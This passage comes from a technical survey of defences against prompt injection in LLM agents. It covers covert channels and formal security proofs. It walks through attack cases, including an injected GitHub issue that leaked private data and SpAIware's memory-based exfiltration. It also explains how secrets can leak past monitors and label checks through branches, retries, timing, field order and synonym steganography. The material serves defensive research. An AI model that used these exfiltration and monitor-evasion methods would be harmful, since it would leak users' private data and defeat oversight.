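Information can cross in two directions in a separated agent. Influence passes inward when an attacker's text affects what the planner or its program does, and secrets pass outward when something an outsider can observe depends on private data. An attacker often needs to influence the reader first and then get private data out. As with typed answers, the number of possible outcomes sets a channel's capacity in bits.

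### Copying a secret into an answer

The simplest leak is for the reader to write the secret in its answer, which requires no covert channel. Dongol analysed three versions of the earlier example in which the reader has the user's private notes when it answers an outsider's email.

| Version | What the plan tries to send | What a hijacked reader can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Untagged | The reader's reply | Anything in the notes |
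| Tagged | The reader's reply, which the policy check refuses | Nothing, if outsiders can't see the refused request |
| Tagged, with a branch | The number 1 or 0, depending on the reader's answer | One bit about the notes |

The untagged version can leak as much as fits in a reply. Researchers have reported direct copying of this kind in real agents, and Dongol models two of the cases, neither of which involved an agent with a quarantined reader. In one, a user asked an agent to look at the open issues in a public GitHub repository. One issue contained an injection, and the agent published private data in a proposed code change. In the other, called SpAIware, a web page made ChatGPT save an instruction in its long-term memory. In later conversations, the instruction made ChatGPT display an image whose web address contained the user's messages, so loading the image sent them to the attacker.

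The tagged version also blocks the honest reply, but a planner can sometimes avoid this by giving the reader fewer inputs. In Dongol's model, an answer is private only if one of the reader's inputs is private. If the reader received the email without the notes, its reply couldn't contain anything from them and would pass the check. This doesn't help when a proper reply needs information from the notes.

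Labels stop copying only if every operation passes them on. Garby and colleagues found that when a program inserts an untrusted value into a string literal, CaMeL's interpreter treats the resulting text as trusted. An attacker's words could then reach an argument that the policy requires to be trusted.

### What a branch reveals

In Dongol's third version, the plan branches on the reader's answer, sending the constant 1 in one branch and the constant 0 in the other. The answer should depend only on the email, but a hijacked reader can base it on the notes. The planner wrote both constants, so neither has a private label and every call passes the check. The outsider still learns one bit about the notes. This is an *implicit flow*, in which the choice of action reveals information about a private value without the program copying it.

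A program with *b* two-way branches and no loops can follow at most 2ᵇ paths, so an outsider who could distinguish all of them would learn at most *b* bits. One of CaMeL-NOVA's screen programs has about 40 branches, which would put its limit at about 40 bits. Most of those branches probably have no effect that an outsider can see, so the real capacity should be much lower. But loops can raise it. For example, a program that repeats one visible branch for each of 100 emails could reveal 100 bits.

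To close this channel, the interpreter has to label actions as well as values. While it runs the code inside a branch, it adds the label of the condition to everything that code does. Sending the constant 1 then counts as private, and the policy blocks it. CaMeL's strict mode is designed to work this way, although Dongol modelled only its normal mode. The extra labels cause the policy to block more actions. In the earlier hotel example, the booking would become untrusted because it depends on an untrusted rating.

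FIDES leaves the channel open for private data because its labels track only values. Costa and colleagues call the resulting guarantee *explicit secrecy* and argue that, combined with their policies on actions, it is enough to stop most practical injection attacks. That is plausible, since copying can reveal far more than a branch can. Dongol's branch example is also purely formal and doesn't run a language model, so it proves that the leak is possible but doesn't measure how often an attacker could make a real reader cause it.

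Benchmark tests on real models give stronger evidence that influence passes inward through branches. CaMeL's strict mode stopped the data-injection attacks that its normal checks had missed, and branch steering succeeded on STEER-Bench.

Reading can also leak information. Costa and colleagues point out that a web search may leave visible traces, such as a change in a site's visitor statistics. In another of Dongol's examples, an injected program reads one of two pages on the attacker's server, depending on a secret. The agent sends no message, but the server's operator can see which page it requested. A monitor can prevent this by blocking reads from the attacker's sources once the agent has read untrusted text. Since a real monitor can rarely identify those sources, it might have to block all outside pages, which would stop the agent from following links between them.

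### The branch that doesn't run

Labelling everything that happens inside a branch still misses what an observer can infer when the branch doesn't run. Fenton described the problem in 1974, and Denning restated it in conventional program code in 1976. Garby and colleagues apply that example to CaMeL's interpreter.

Suppose an agent manages a bank account whose balance is private. If a program emails an outsider only when the balance is above some threshold, CaMeL refuses the email, because the condition is private. The following program reveals the same fact through two extra variables:

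```
tmp  = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(to=outsider, body="Done")
```

CaMeL adds the private label to a variable only if the program changes that variable while running a private branch. The table shows both possible runs.

| Part of the program | Balance above the threshold | Balance at or below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
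| The first two lines | `tmp` and `rich` are true and public | `tmp` and `rich` are true and public |
| `if balance > threshold` | Runs, so `tmp` becomes false and private | Doesn't run, so `tmp` stays true and public |
| `if tmp` | Doesn't run, so `rich` stays true and public | Runs on a public condition, so `rich` becomes false and stays public |
| `if rich` | Runs on a public condition, so the email goes out | Doesn't run, so there is no email |

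In both runs `rich` ends up public, and its value shows whether the balance is above the threshold, so the program can reveal one bit each time it runs. The simpler program is refused only if conditions are labelled, so the example appears to concern strict mode. If it does, strict mode doesn't fully close the channel it was designed to close.

An attacker can't simply insert this program, because CaMeL's planner writes the code before anything reads untrusted text. A planner might write something similar by accident, since programmers often set a default value and change it inside a branch. A user could also paste an attacker's text into the request. Garby and colleagues present the example as a flaw in the interpreter's rules, and it isn't evidence that anyone has stolen data from a running agent this way.

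One way to close the gap is to examine the whole program first. If either outcome of a private condition could change a variable, the variable gets the private label whichever outcome occurs. CaMeL could do this because it has the complete program before it runs anything. But the analysis would also label some variables that reveal nothing private, causing some unnecessary refusals.

The other way is to stop the run when code inside a private branch tries to change something public. In the example, the program stops at `tmp = False` if the balance is above the threshold, so the email doesn't go out in either case. Garby and colleagues apply the rule to conversations with a model, since a conversation can store information as a variable can. One of their test programs sends a model a message to remember that *x* is false, then a message to make *x* true, but only if a secret is true, and finally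 a request for *x*. Their interpreter stops at the second message, because sending it would let a private condition change a public conversation.

### Refusals and retries

The program stops only when the balance is above the threshold, so an outsider who can tell that it stopped also learns one bit. Most information-flow systems accept a leak of this size, and one bit about a bank balance is usually of little use.

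An attacker who can repeat the run with a different question each time can combine the leaked bits. Suppose the balance is a whole number of dollars below one million. The first run could reveal whether it is at least 500,000, and each later run could halve the remaining range. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the exact balance.

CaMeL's retry loop could make this repetition possible. When a program fails, the planner writes another, and ordinary Python code outside the interpreter manages the retries. Garby and colleagues object that each attempt starts with clean labels, even though the planner now has information from the previous failure. CaMeL censors error messages to limit what they reveal, but it offers no formal guarantee that this works, and the planner is still told that the attempt failed.

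The loop can carry information in both directions. A failure may depend on private data, which an outsider could then infer from what the agent does next. A failure may also depend on an attacker's text, and the planner then writes the next program with some information about text that was meant to be hidden from it.

How much a retry loop can leak depends on when it stops. If it retries only after a failure and gives up after ten attempts, it can end in 11 ways: success on one of the ten attempts, or no success. If an outsider can see only which of these happened, the loop reveals at most log₂ 11 bits, or about 3.5. To learn the whole balance, an attacker would need new runs even after a success. An assistant that starts a run for every incoming email could allow this, because the attacker can send more emails.

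Randori avoids this problem because its planner corrects its mistakes on made-up data and doesn't get another attempt after the program has run on real data. This also prevents a retry from repeating a payment from an earlier attempt. But if a label check fails during the real run, the task fails, and Garby and colleagues regard this lack of error recovery as a considerable weakness.

Another approach is to limit the total amount of information that can leak. *Trident*'s feedback budget does this within a single task. Metere's monitor, which checks everything an agent sends out, gives each destination an allowance of bits. A scanner estimates how much data a message could be hiding, and the monitor deducts that amount. For example, a block of *n* characters in base64, a common way to write binary data as text, can hold up to 6*n* bits. The allowance refills at a fixed rate, and when it runs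 out, the monitor delays or cancels suspicious messages.

This limits leaks across many runs only if the scanner recognises them. An ordinary reply would probably look harmless to the scanner even if the reply's arrival were the signal. Metere accepts that an agent can always reveal one bit by sending or withholding a message, and aims only to make large leaks impractically slow.

A visible refusal can reveal more than one bit. In Dongol's tagged example, the policy refuses to send a reply based on the private notes. If an error message or public log shows the full refused request, an outsider can read the hijacked reply there. Showing only the name of the refused tool is harmless in this case, because the agent tries to send an email whatever the notes contain.

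Even a refusal that reveals only the tool's name can leak private information. In another example, a private setting determines whether an agent may use an internal tool, and an injection makes the agent try it. If the error message names the tool, it reveals the setting. Dongol advises designers not to reveal arguments in refusals. Given this example, hiding refusals from outsiders altogether seems safer, although the user may still need to know why a task failed.

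### Timing and order

An agent that sends the same message in every case can still reveal information through the message's arrival time. Dongol demonstrates this with a simpler agent that has a fixed plan but no separate reader. Its model reads emails and can attempt its own tool calls, and a monitor checks each call.

Suppose a user must approve every reply. If her approval is valid for any message, an injected call can use it to send private data, and the monitor then blocks the reply she approved. Requiring her to approve the exact text prevents this, but a small leak remains.

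1. The agent's memory contains a private value, and Alice approves a reply to an outsider.
2. An email from the outsider tells the agent to send the private value, and the model tries to do so before the plan sends the reply.
3. If the private value differs from the approved reply, the monitor silently refuses the injected call. The reply goes out at its planned step.
4. If they happen to be identical, the monitor allows the injected call. This uses up the approval, so the monitor refuses the planned copy.

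The outsider receives exactly one message, containing the approved text, whether or not the private value matches that text. But the message arrives one step early if they match, so anyone who knows the usual timing can tell whether they do.

Testing whether a private value equals one particular number usually reveals very little. If the value is equally likely to be any of a million numbers, the test reveals only about 0.00002 bits on average, because the answer is almost always no. A question that halves the range reveals a full bit. Dongol proved that the contents and order of the messages reveal nothing in this example, provided the model can't keep obeying injections forever, so the leak comes entirely from timing. However, the steps in the proof are abstract, and a real model's response times may vary too much for anyone to notice one missing step.

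A quarantined reader can't send anything, but its answers can still affect when the program sends a message. If an answer determines whether the program does extra work before sending a fixed reply, the delay may reveal the answer. An outsider who can reliably distinguish eight delays could learn up to three bits from each message.

Metere's monitor can add a random delay to each message or release messages on a fixed schedule. Random delays make the timing signal less clear but don't remove it, since an attacker can average over many messages. A fixed schedule removes it as long as something goes out at every scheduled time, which may require filler messages. Filler could work between two computers, but someone who emails an assistant wouldn't want a steady stream of empty replies.

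The number of messages can carry information too. Dongol describes a monitor that lets an agent fetch a newsletter but no other page. An injection makes the agent request the newsletter if a secret is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise. The monitor refuses the forbidden request, but anyone who can see whether the agent fetched the newsletter learns whether the secret is 0. Some of Dongol's security results compare only runs with the same number of messages, so they don't rule out this kind of leak.

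The order of items within a message can also leak information, including in typed answers. If a reader returns a record with ten named fields, it can arrange them in 10! = 3,628,800 ways. The order could therefore carry almost 22 bits, enough for the bank balance, even if every value in the record is correct. The controller can easily remove this channel by sorting the fields, as Metere's monitor does with outgoing structured data.

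### Hidden messages in ordinary text

Free text gives an attacker many more ways to hide information, because the same thing can be written in many ways. Two people could agree, for example, that "big" stands for 0 and "large" for 1. In *StegoGuard-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) tested defences against messages hidden this way. They also tested defences against messages hidden by controlling which of its likely next tokens the model picks, and by inserting invisible characters.

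The experiment started with 160 ordinary responses from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and included a check that a receiver could decode each hidden message without any defence. The main comparison used the 104 responses that could carry all three kinds of message. Rewriting every response prevented the receiver from recovering the complete message in 103 of the 104 cases that used synonyms. Rewriting only the responses flagged by a detector set to avoid false alarms prevented this in only one case. A more sensitive setting gave better protection but also changed 35 of the 104 responses that contained no hidden message.

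The rewriting therefore worked well, but the detector failed. Better detectors may not solve this completely. Dimgba and Williams cite methods that hide a message without changing how likely each possible text is, so the text alone contains no statistical evidence of the message. Rewriting everything avoids the need for detection, but it also changes every legitimate message.

A defense that blocks most complete messages can still let parts of them through. A receiver who recovers half the bits of a 20-bit balance has narrowed about a million possibilities to about a thousand. In a smaller test with 48 responses and four rounds, a simulated attacker that switched between methods recovered more bits, though the gains weren't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Randomly varying the rewriting gave no lasting advantage.

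Metere's monitor does most of this without a detector. It removes invisible characters, replaces lookalike letters, and replaces synonyms with one standard word. It can also have a model rephrase the whole message. Metere tested it against 15 methods of hiding data in text, images and audio, and measured how much information the recovered bits contained about the hidden ones. The result was zero for every channel except the average brightness of images, which the monitor could limit but not remove without ruining the picture. Metere designed both the monitor and the tests, so the zeros show that the monitor stops those methods, but not that it would stop a new one.

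Both studies examine text leaving a system, which in a separated agent would be a reply or summary that the plan sends to an outsider. They also assume the sender has more control than a hijacked reader would. To decode the messages hidden in token choices, the receiver needs the same model, the same prompt and several secret settings. Dimgba and Williams imagine a sender who intercepts the output and has a copy of the model, or who has tampered with the software that runs it. An attacker who only injects an email has no such control over individual tokens. The attacker could instruct the reader to choose particular synonyms, but neither study tested whether a hijacked reader could do this reliably.

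These defences would help much less between a reader and a planner. A hidden code can carry secrets out because the attacker can know how to decode it, but the planner doesn't have the key and wouldn't be looking for a code. An attacker who wants to influence the planner would do better with an ordinary sentence, like the false claim about a missing string that misled Twin Agent. Paraphrasing that sentence would preserve the claim.

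The rewriting model also has to read hostile text, so it needs the same isolation as any other reader. Metere gives it a fixed prompt and marks the message as data, but this still relies on the model to follow the prompt. If the rewriting model is unavailable, the monitor sends the message without rewriting it.

Labels handle hidden messages more simply because they don't depend on the wording. If the reader had access to the private notes, its reply is labeled private even if the notes are disguised, and the policy check blocks it. Disguise matters when a user can read the reply and approve it anyway. The user would notice if the reply quoted the notes, but not if it encoded them in its choice of synonyms.

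## What has been proved about these designs?

Tests can easily miss leaks like these, because the agent behaves normally in nearly every run. A proof covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has tried. But it applies to a mathematical model of an agent, and it rules out only the leaks covered by its definition of security. Researchers have used three main definitions for agents that handle untrusted text, and some very simple agents are secure under one but not another. CaMeL has no comparable proof, and Garby and colleagues note that its designers call formalising it a "crucial direction" for further work.

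### Explicit secrecy

Costa and colleagues showed that the taint tracking in FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy, which rules out copying private data somewhere an outsider can see it.

Let *d* be all the data that an agent's tools can read or change. Write *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ if two versions of this data contain the same public information but possibly different secrets. For any sequence of tool calls the agent makes, let *g* be the combined effect of those calls on the data. Explicit secrecy requires that

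*d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ implies *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂).

In other words, repeating the same calls with different secrets must leave the public data the same. If an agent copies a private bank balance into a public message, *g* produces a different message for each balance, so the agent fails. If it instead sends "1" when the balance is above some threshold and "0" otherwise, it passes, because each branch has its own *g*, which sends the same character whatever the balance is. The message still reveals one bit about the balance.

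Explicit secrecy does not cover what an outsider can infer from which calls the agent makes, their timing, or the size of network packets. The proof treats the model as a deterministic function, whereas deployed models usually choose tokens at random. It also covers only confidentiality, so protection against injected actions has to come from FIDES's separate policy on consequential actions.

Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee but judged it too restrictive. It would have stopped an agent from calling any tool that might write something public once the agent had called one that might read private data.

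### Noninterference

That stronger guarantee is noninterference, under which nothing an observer sees may depend on the secrets. If *O*(*d*) is everything the observer sees when the agent runs on data *d*, then

*d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ implies *O*(*d*₁) = *O*(*d*₂).

The agent that sends "1" or "0" fails this test. The same definition works for integrity if the attacker's text replaces the secrets and *O* contains only the values labelled trusted. Changing the attacker's text must then not change any trusted value.

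Garby and colleagues proved a version of noninterference for LLMbda, their programming language for agents. They had to adapt the definition because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and because a program may not finish, for example if a label check stops it. For each secret, they consider the probability of each outcome the observer could see. These probabilities add up to less than 1 if some runs don't finish.

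Let *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ be the probabilities for two different secrets. The program is secure if there is a third set of probabilities, *ω*, that adds up to at most 1 and satisfies

*μ*₁(*q*) ≤ *ω*(*q*) and *μ*₂(*q*) ≤ *ω*(*q*) for every outcome *q*.

This means that the two cases could become identical if more of the unfinished runs finished. The program in this table passes:

| Secret | Sends "yes" | Sends "no" | Doesn't finish |
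|---|---|---|---|
| True | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| False | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Here *ω* can give each message a probability of 50%. A program fails if it sends "yes" 80% of the time for one secret and 20% of the time for the other, and "no" otherwise, because its *ω* would have to give each message a probability of at least 80%, which adds up to at least 160%.

The definition still lets a secret affect whether a program finishes, but Garby and colleagues proved a limit on this leak. The statistical distance between the two cases, which is half the sum of the differences in the outcome probabilities, can't exceed the average chance that the program doesn't finish. In the table, both are 25%. The limit applies to a single run, so an attacker who can run the program repeatedly may learn more.

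The proof that LLMbda meets the definition uses a second version of LLMbda's rules. This version skips a computation as soon as its label shows that it depends on something the observer can't see, and substitutes an empty value. Skipping can only make a program finish more often, so every outcome is at least as likely as before. The second version never uses the hidden data, so it gives the same probabilities for both secrets. Those probabilities are the *ω* that the definition requires.

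The theorem covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes during the run, whereas Costa and colleagues' proof covers one particular agent loop. Garby and colleagues checked the theorem's proof with Lean, software that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. The interpreter that runs their agents is also written in Lean. Another theorem shows that the interpreter's results follow the probabilities in the definition, assuming that the model's answers are independent draws from fixed distributions.

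The theorem doesn't cover timing, because the language has no clock. It also treats every data source as part of the program, which simplifies how real tools behave. It takes the labels as given, so it holds even when they mark an attacker's text as trusted. This can happen in Randori, which leaves transaction descriptions unmarked.

### Endorsement and practice runs

An endorsement deliberately breaks the integrity guarantee by letting an attacker's text affect a trusted value. Garby and colleagues proved that it can't also break confidentiality. They treat each label as a pair (*i*, *s*) of integrity and confidentiality. Endorsing a value changes only *i*, so an untrusted secret becomes a trusted secret.

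The theorem also holds for an observer who can see public values, trusted or not, whatever untrusted text the attacker chooses and however the program endorses it. A plan that endorses a false account number may pay the attacker, but the endorsement can't turn the user's private notes into public data. A plan without endorsements can't break the tools' policies, even if a completely compromised model wrote it, provided the developer has labelled every source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool.

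LLMbda also tracks labels through retries, which can block actions the user requested. Suppose a plan reads an untrusted file and then fails. If the planner receives the error, its conversation becomes untrusted, and so does the next plan it writes. The policy would then block a payment even if the user had asked for it.

Randori's practice runs avoid this because no outsider wrote the made-up data, so the errors it causes are trusted. However, label violations don't produce errors during practice, so practice can't show the planner that a policy will block its plan.

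### Counting only what an injection adds

Some agents violate noninterference even though they do exactly what their users want. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice authorises an assistant to send her calendar to anyone who emails a meeting request. The assistant violates noninterference because it sends private data to outsiders. The usual remedy is a separate policy for each task that states what the agent may reveal.

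Dongol instead uses the task as the standard. His definition, *relative security*, compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The idea comes from research on processor attacks such as Spectre, where a processor runs instructions ahead of time and may leak data that the program would not leak if its instructions ran in order.

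Say that an agent *separates* two secrets, *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, if some input from the attacker makes it behave visibly differently for each. If *A* is the real agent and *R* the reference agent, relative security requires that, starting from the same memory,

*A* separates *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ implies *R* separates *σ*₁ and *σ*₂.

The attacker may use a different input with each agent. Suppose someone emails Alice's assistant the instruction "send your calendar" without requesting a meeting, and the model obeys. This breaks Alice's rule, but relative security doesn't count it as a leak because the attacker could have got the same calendar from the reference agent by requesting a meeting. If the assistant also has access to a password reset code, an injection could make it include the code in its reply. The reference agent never sends the code, whatever the email contains, so this counts as a leak.

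The table shows the results of applying the definitions to these two agents and to Dongol's earlier example of a tagged plan that sends 1 or 0 depending on the reader's answer.

| Agent | Explicit secrecy | Noninterference | Relative security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the calendar, as intended | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Can be made to add the reset code | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Reveals a secret through a branch | Passes | Fails | Fails |

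Relative security matches common sense best on these three agents, but it can also accept a serious leak. Suppose the task lets an outsider guess a secret PIN and learn whether the guess is right, and an injection makes the agent send the whole PIN. The definition accepts this injection because the reference agent's replies would also distinguish any two PINs if the attacker guessed one of them. Yet the attacker gets in one message what might have taken thousands of guesses. Dongol also defines a stricter *uniform* version, in which the reference agent's input can't depend on the secrets. This version rejects the injection.

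The definition also doesn't cover harm that reveals no information, such as deleting a folder. A monitor that blocks every call satisfies the definition, because the reference agent has the same monitor and is equally useless.

### The fence theorem

Dongol's most general positive result concerns a *fence*, a rule that takes tools away from an agent once it reads untrusted text. The theorem is that any plan is relatively secure if, at the first untrusted read, the monitor permanently revokes every tool that an injected instruction could call. The plan must already be fixed, but the model that reads the text doesn't have to be a separate one without tools.

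In Dongol's example of the email summariser that leaks an account number through a web address, the monitor revokes the page-loading tool as the agent reads the email. The model may still try to load the page, but the monitor silently refuses. The attempt changes nothing the attacker can see, so the agent carries on as the reference agent would. The proof extends this argument to all plans, under four conditions:

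- Each injected instruction makes a single tool call. If an injection could run a whole program, it might put a secret into a variable that the plan later sends. Dongol proved a separate theorem for such programs, which requires a sandbox that discards their changes and a fence that also covers reading.
- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. Its decision to obey can't depend on a secret or on an earlier refusal. This is a significant restriction, because a real model's behaviour may depend on anything in its history.
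- The attacker sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing. The theorem also compares only runs in which the same number of messages reach the attacker between reads.
- If the agent runs indefinitely, the model can't keep obeying injections forever.

Dongol used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to generate the theorems and proofs, and the proof checker Isabelle/HOL verified them. The development has about 31,600 lines.

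A fence can block legitimate work. The Project X plan has to send an email after reading the mailbox. If an injection could call the email tool, the fence would have to revoke that tool, which would also block the summary. A separate reader without tools avoids this problem.

The timing of the fence matters too. In three of Dongol's examples, the plan itself calls a lock that disables sending for the rest of the run:

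| Fence | Order of steps | What an injection can send before the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Read the email, read a secret, lock | The new secret, as well as anything already in memory |
| Middle | Read the email, lock, read a secret | Private data already in the agent's memory |
| Early | Lock, read the email | Nothing |

The middle fence may not be enough, even though it locks before the plan reads the secret. The agent may still have private data from an earlier session, and the model can follow the email's instructions as soon as it has read them.

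Restoring a tool too soon also causes a leak. In another example, an agent handles one report after another, and each new report restores its permission to send. An old email stays in the model's history, so the model can follow the email's instructions and send the new report. The agent needs a fresh session without the old text before it gets the tool back.

The word "every" in the theorem also matters. In an attack Dongol models, a malicious server hides an instruction in one of its tool descriptions. The instruction makes the agent send Alice's message to the attacker through a different, trusted mail server, so revoking only the malicious server's tools doesn't stop the attack.

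### What a real product would have to guarantee

The proofs also depend on seven assumptions about the software around the model.

| Assumption | Requirement | How a product could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | Ordinary code runs the plan, and the model can't skip or change steps | The model chooses each action as it goes |
| Complete mediation | The monitor checks every tool call and every untrusted read | The agent uses a browser that the monitor doesn't control |
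| Mediated reads | Text reaches the model only after the monitor allows the read | The software adds a document to the history first and checks it later |
| Silent denials | Outsiders can't detect a refused call | An error message or public log shows it |
| Limited observation | Outsiders can't see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps | Displaying a reply loads an image from the attacker's server |
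| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model kept from untrusted text | The agent has long-term memory |
| Trusted channels | Outsiders can't write to sources that the system trusts | A trusted calendar accepts invitations from anyone |

Trusted execution and fresh sessions are probably the hardest conditions to meet. The ordinary agent loop violates trusted execution because the model chooses every call and there is no fixed plan to compare it with. Long-term memory is designed to carry information between sessions, so it violates the fresh-session condition, and the SpAIware attack exploited this in ChatGPT. Dongol's fix treats loading the memory as another untrusted read, which revokes the tools again. This restores the guarantee, but an agent that loads its memory at the start of every session would lose those tools almost immediately.

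Browsers and shared calendars also put complete mediation and trusted channels at risk. The model does not cover web search if an attacker runs the search engine, because the attacker could read private data in the query and choose results based on it.

### Does an agent need two models?

The fence theorem guarantees protection for a fixed plan without requiring a separate reader. The noninterference theorem doesn't require permanent separation either, which supports Garby and colleagues' argument that each program should set up isolation only when it needs it. In LLMbda, a quarantined reader is a short library function, which the noninterference theorem covers like any other code.

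Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) make a similar argument in *Language-Based Agent Control*. In their system, an agent can start a second agent that reads untrusted text and returns a labelled value, which the first agent passes on without inspecting it. The second agent can also call tools, but its label becomes more restrictive as it reads, and the system checks that label against the policy before each call.

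Garby and colleagues' system, TypeGuard (called ELBA in a later version), has the model write programs in Haskell. Haskell's type system records what kinds of effect a program can have, as well as what kinds of value it handles. For example, a developer might want an agent to add entries to a bibliography only if they come from a particular database. The developer gives database entries a type that the agent's code can't create itself, and makes the file-writing function accept only that type. If the model writes code that adds a made-up entry, the type checker rejects the program before it runs and returns the error to the model. To control information flow, the system uses LIO, an existing Haskell library that checks labels while the program runs.

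TACIT, by Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, uses the programming language Scala. Its types record which *capabilities* a piece of code uses, such as permission to write to a file or contact a website. Private text arrives in a wrapper that accepts only functions with no capabilities:

```
secret.map(text => text.toUpperCase)   // accepted
secret.map(text => file.write(text))   // rejected
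```

The agent can therefore transform private text but can't send it anywhere. If a model has to read the text, for instance to summarise it, the program passes it to a second, trusted model, whose answer stays in the wrapper. TACIT keeps two models but almost reverses the usual arrangement, since the main agent may read untrusted text directly while the wrapper hides private text from it.

Odersky and colleagues tested this on a software project with a folder of secrets, using 120 combinations of tasks and injections and 11 requests in which the user asked for the secrets. No secrets leaked with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or MiniMax M2.5. Without the wrapper, the secrets stayed safe in 98.5% of trials with Claude and 91.6% with MiniMax. On AgentDojo, TACIT's utility was similar to CaMeL's. Garby and colleagues attribute the one attack that succeeded there to the benchmark's scoring, which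 counts an attack as successful if the agent merely quotes a malicious hotel review.

Typed code also had little effect on ordinary performance. In customer-service tests with three models, agents writing Scala scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than agents calling tools in the usual way. On SWE-bench Lite, the score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

Less has been proved about TACIT than about LLMbda. TACIT's underlying type system has machine-checked proofs, and *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) adds a Lean proof for an extended version of that system. But Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to prove that the restricted Scala their agents use provides the promised protection. The types also don't prevent an injection from misusing a capability the agent legitimately has. For example, if a task requires permission to make payments, well-typed code can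 still pay the wrong person.

TypeGuard's policies reduced task completion much more than TACIT's did. Garby and colleagues report that TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 AgentDojo Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on, while CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. Zhou and colleagues report that the later version completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL when both had policies on.

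TypeGuard's perfect score against the 105 Slack attacks is weaker evidence than it seems. In the later tests, all the models resisted every attack even with the policies off, so Zhou and colleagues simulated an attacker whose injections always work. Whenever an agent read text containing AgentDojo's injection marker, they removed the agent's real task and left only the attacker's text. They ran 735 of these attacks on each model.

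| Model | Attacks resisted, policies off | Attacks resisted, policies on | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

This is a much better test of the policies, because it doesn't rely on the model to resist attacks. But it still uses AgentDojo's fixed goals, so it doesn't show what happens when an attacker looks for a harmful action that the policies allow.

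The results with policies off also support Garby and colleagues' main objection to giving up the split. In their banking tests, a fixed plan alone blocked about two thirds of the attacks. TACIT and TypeGuard let the agent write new code after it has read untrusted text, so an injection can lead the agent to try to call any tool it has. The type rules and their accompanying checks then have to stop every attack that fools the model.

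Zhou and colleagues respond that these rules are built on established software. LIO has its own published proofs, whereas CaMeL depends on a custom interpreter, in which Garby and colleagues found several flaws. Using LIO is a good reason to trust the enforcement, but the developer still has to write the policies. If the developer forgets to restrict a dangerous tool, an attacker can exploit the mistake in a fixed plan only if the plan already calls that tool. If the model that chooses the tools also reads the untrusted text, any injection that fools it can make it call the tool.

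## Do products in use hide untrusted text this way?

Two widely used agents, Google's in Chrome and Anthropic's Claude Code, only partly hide untrusted text this way. In both, the model that chooses the tool calls (the main model, below) still reads a lot of it. Microsoft has released an experimental version of FIDES that can hide untrusted text from the main model, but developers have to switch it on.

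| Product | Model kept from untrusted text | What that model receives | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, web lookups | Main model, for most web pages | Another model's written answer about the page | In general use |
| Claude Code, auto mode | A model that checks actions | The user's messages, most tool calls and a project instruction file | Default setting |
| Chrome's agent | A model that checks actions | A description of the proposed action | In use |
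| Archestra | Main model | Numbers that stand for multiple-choice answers | Open-source product |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Main model | Variable names and a reader's output | Experimental |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | None | Not applicable, as it only labels text | Experimental |

### A written answer in place of the web page

Claude Code comes closest to Willison's split when it looks something up online. As Anthropic describes the current version, the main model usually sends a web address and a question to another model, which reads the page and returns an answer. For some users, a subagent (a separate run of a model with its own history) does this, and it runs by default on one of Anthropic's smaller Haiku models.

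The small model's answer is free text and the main model reads it, which breaks Willison's central rule. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), an independent inspection of an earlier version, found that the software cut the page to 100 KB of text, added the main model's question, and asked the small model for a concise answer with no quotation longer than 125 characters. That limit was only an instruction, so the small model could ignore it if the page had hijacked it. Twin Agent enforces the length limit on its hints outside the model.

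An injection has to survive being summarised to reach the main model, which probably stops some attacks, but Anthropic gives no figure for this step alone. The main model can also bypass the reader by downloading a page with an ordinary shell command, if the user allows such commands. For developers using Anthropic's API, the tool described in Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* works differently, and Claude itself reads the full text of the page.

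Anthropic now makes a more modest security claim for the separate context. In August 2026, its documentation still described the separate context as a way "to avoid injecting potentially malicious prompts". By November, it stated only that Claude receives an answer instead of the raw page. The newer wording is more accurate. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that a main agent may trust a subagent's report more than a raw web page because the report came from "us", and that attackers can exploit this. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the report first, but if it finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the report with a warning added.

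Archestra, a smaller company, closes this gap with typed answers. *The Archestra Dual LLM Pattern* (Iskhakov, 2025) explains that the main model sends multiple-choice questions about a hidden tool result to the quarantined reader, which returns only the number of an option. In the example, four questions establish that a GitHub issue is a request for a documentation change, mentions particular files and isn't urgent. The issue also contains an order to publish secret keys, but that order never reaches the main model. If the three yes-or-no questions had two options each and the other had five, the answers carry about 5.3 bits in total.

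Iskhakov reports that the method rarely fails and that the system asks the user to decide when it does, but he gives no measurements. Archestra can apply the protocol automatically when a tool result looks suspicious, but the protection then again depends on detecting the attack. Developers can also require the protocol for every result from a given tool, which is safer.

### A veto that doesn't see the page

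Chrome's agent gives its main model the pages it visits, because the model needs them to decide what to do next. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) accepts that this makes the model "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection. Google therefore added a second model, the User Alignment Critic, partly inspired by the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL.

1. The main model reads the page and proposes an action.
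2. The critic receives metadata about the action, without the page's unfiltered content, and judges whether the action serves the user's stated goal.
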